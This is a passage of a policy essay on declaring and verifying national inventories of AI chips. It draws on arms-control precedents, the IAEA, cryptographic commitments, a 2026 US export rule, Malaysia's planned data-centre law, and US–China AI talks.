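Delays this long would be a serious problem for chips. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the number of chips that a given training run needs falls to about a quarter in nine months, a thirteenth in 17 months and a fifty-sixth in 27 months. A state that hid 1,000 chips for as long as the Soviet Union hid its SS-23s could then use them for a training run that would have needed 56,000 at the start.

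### Who found the gaps

Counting declared items exposed none of these omissions. Chemical samples did in two cases, but most of the evidence came from satellites, spies, defectors and new governments. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* similarly concludes that the IAEA finds suspect sites mainly through voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, and that these tips "appear to be irreplaceable". The IAEA also analyses its own information, but none of its independent methods for finding undeclared sites is nearly as thorough as its checks at declared ones.

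A tip is useful only if inspectors are allowed to act on it. In states with only the standard agreement, the IAEA has very limited rights to investigate a suspicious site, and it does not certify that these states have no undeclared facilities. In states that also have an additional protocol, the agency can ask to go almost anywhere.

In theory, the agency can report a state to the UN Security Council without proof of cheating if it cannot verify the state's compliance, and a refusal to admit inspectors can count against the state. In practice, the agency lets many anomalies pass and seems to reserve formal reports for cases with strong evidence. A chip inspectorate would probably do the same, since it would find clerical errors at every large site.

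The known cases can't show how often states cheat without getting caught, but they do suggest that honesty depends on politics as much as on inspection. Ford (2020), in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, reviewed 35 years of American assessments and found that Moscow's violations rose and fell with international tension. Ford wrote as a US official, but the pattern also fits South Africa, which declared its material fully when it no longer wanted the bombs. The United States and China would begin a chip baseline with much worse relations than Washington and Moscow had in 1991.

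### Secrets and targets

A list of chips would reveal more than a list of tanks. A competitor who knew the number, model and network layout of a company's chips could estimate the largest AI system the company could train, see which supplier it was moving to, and guess when its next expansion would open. Most of the chips belong to companies, which have often promised their customers confidentiality.

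Arms control agreements have covered privately owned facilities before. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors have visited commercial chemical plants thousands of times, and during a challenge inspection the host may cover equipment and papers unrelated to the treaty. The IAEA keeps the details of states' declarations confidential. These arrangements would protect a company's secrets fairly well from competitors, but less well from a foreign government whose citizens work for the inspectorate.

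Governments may worry more that disclosing the locations of their data centers would give adversaries a list of targets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* answers that nearly all states have disclosed where their civil nuclear facilities are, and that Washington and Moscow even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. These precedents are less reassuring for data centers, which can't leave in a crisis like a mobile missile or survive a near miss like a silo.

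Satellite images and public records, however, already show the locations of many of the largest data centers, so declaring them would give a hostile air force almost no new information. The objection that declarations expose targets is much stronger for military clusters and for smaller sites that nobody has noticed, which are also the sites inspectors most need a state to declare.

India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites, with coordinates, every January, even through several crises. The agreement protects only the sites on the lists, which gives both governments a reason to declare them. But it doesn't provide for inspections, so neither government can confirm that the other's list is complete.

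A state could also commit to a list without handing it over. For each of its 50 sites, the imaginary country would combine the entry with a long random number and compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the entry. It would give the other side only the 50 codes. When inspectors chose one, the country would reveal that entry and its random number. The inspectors would then recompute the code to confirm that nobody had changed the entry since the cut-off date. If they found chips somewhere else, the country would have to produce an entry for that place that matched one of the 50 codes, or admit it had left the place out.

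This would let a nervous state disclose its sites a few at a time. But the other side could not compare the whole list with sales records or satellite images until the last entry was open, so the search for omissions would start late.

### The US rule of November 2026

No government publishes or exchanges anything like these lists for AI chips, but a few have begun to collect parts of them. A US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts chip supplies to data centers that serve Chinese companies. The information it requires is mainly about customers. According to Holland & Knight, exporters must find out how a foreign data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center cannot or will not answer, the government presumes that the exporter knew of the Chinese customers. Data centers that already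 serve such customers on a large scale have 90 days, until about mid-February, to obtain a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

The presumption is a clever way to get information from foreign companies that the US government cannot inspect, because they lose their supply of chips if they don't disclose it. But it provides only the names of those who rent computing, and a baseline needs the number and identity of the machines.

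The rule is a step back on that point because it abolished the Data Center Validated End User authorization. The authorization had let approved foreign operators receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, and had required them to keep inventory logs. That requirement was the nearest thing in US export law to a chip declaration. The Commerce Department can still write similar duties into individual licences, but they would vary between operators.

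### Malaysia's plan

Malaysia is planning something closer to a national inventory. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that companies that want to build data centers would have to disclose who operates them, where they are, and how many AI chips they are bringing in. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* reports that they would also have to disclose power use and name their largest customers, and that the government wants to monitor each site throughout its life, not only at approval. The bill should reach Parliament in 2027.

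Malaysia's government has little information to start from. On 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament that "We do not even know who is importing these chips", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked the United States for a list of the buyers.

This is surprising because Malaysia has controlled the movement of American AI chips since 2025. Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* reported that chips would need permits to enter the country as well as to leave it. But The Straits Times describes the controls as covering exports, transit and transshipment. If so, a chip that arrived and stayed would have left no record. Either way, a government that wants to declare its chips may first have to ask a foreign supplier which chips it has.

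The plan would leave gaps even if it worked perfectly. It covers only chips that fall under US export controls, so a data center full of Huawei processors could leave them out of its report. Operators who rent out space and power often do not know who ultimately uses the machines in their buildings, and most have signed confidentiality agreements. Royce Tan, a Malaysian analyst, wants the government to set up a secure reporting system before it asks for any information.

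The power figures would be only a rough check on the number of chips, as they are at any site. Nvidia rates its H100 at 700 watts and its newer B200 at 1,000 watts, so 14 megawatts of chips could be 20,000 H100s or 14,000 B200s, and Tom's Hardware points out that either chip may not draw its rated power in practice. Johari has not said whether operators would have to give chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would visit. Without those, Malaysia's list would be unverified.

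A less noticed part of the plan, which would make operators pay for all the electricity capacity they reserve, may help more. An operator that reserved 100 megawatts and used 50 would still pay for all 100. The rule is meant to stop companies from hoarding power, but it would also make it expensive to rent an empty building as cover for chips that have gone elsewhere.

### The US–China dialogue

To matter, a baseline would have to include the United States and China, and the two governments have only begun to talk about AI. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces the talks to a May 2026 summit in Beijing. At a second summit, in Washington in September, the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which Donald Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". They also agreed to open a channel for communicating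 about AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement does not appear in any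 written statement from the summit, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The published outcomes do not mention declaring chips or admitting inspectors. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how even the military understanding would work.

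Inspectors with access could use existing methods to count the machines at large declared sites, but some American officials think verification is hopeless. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said in September that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). His claim goes too far for chips at declared sites, but it is more convincing for hidden sites or for what the chips are computing. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, makes a political argument in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He suggests that September's modest results may be close to the most that the relationship can bear, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

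Some observers are more hopeful about the talks because they expect less from them. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, argued before the September summit that the leaders did not need a formal agreement and only had to create political space by acknowledging the risks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an incident channel would first require each government to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. Each government would then have an office that receives confidential reports from AI companies and decides what to pass to the other side. A baseline declaration would also need such an office, although incident reporting would not itself produce a chip count.

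Researchers from the two countries are also working together on verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) consider three ways to check commitments, based on oversight, technical proofs and computing infrastructure. They warn that the methods differ in maturity and still need testing with governments and industry.

Unofficial work of this kind has preceded treaties before. In 1986 a private American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site, two years before the first INF inspectors arrived. In a comparable experiment now, American and Chinese engineers would use the same procedure to count the chips in one commercial data center in each country and publish how many they got wrong.
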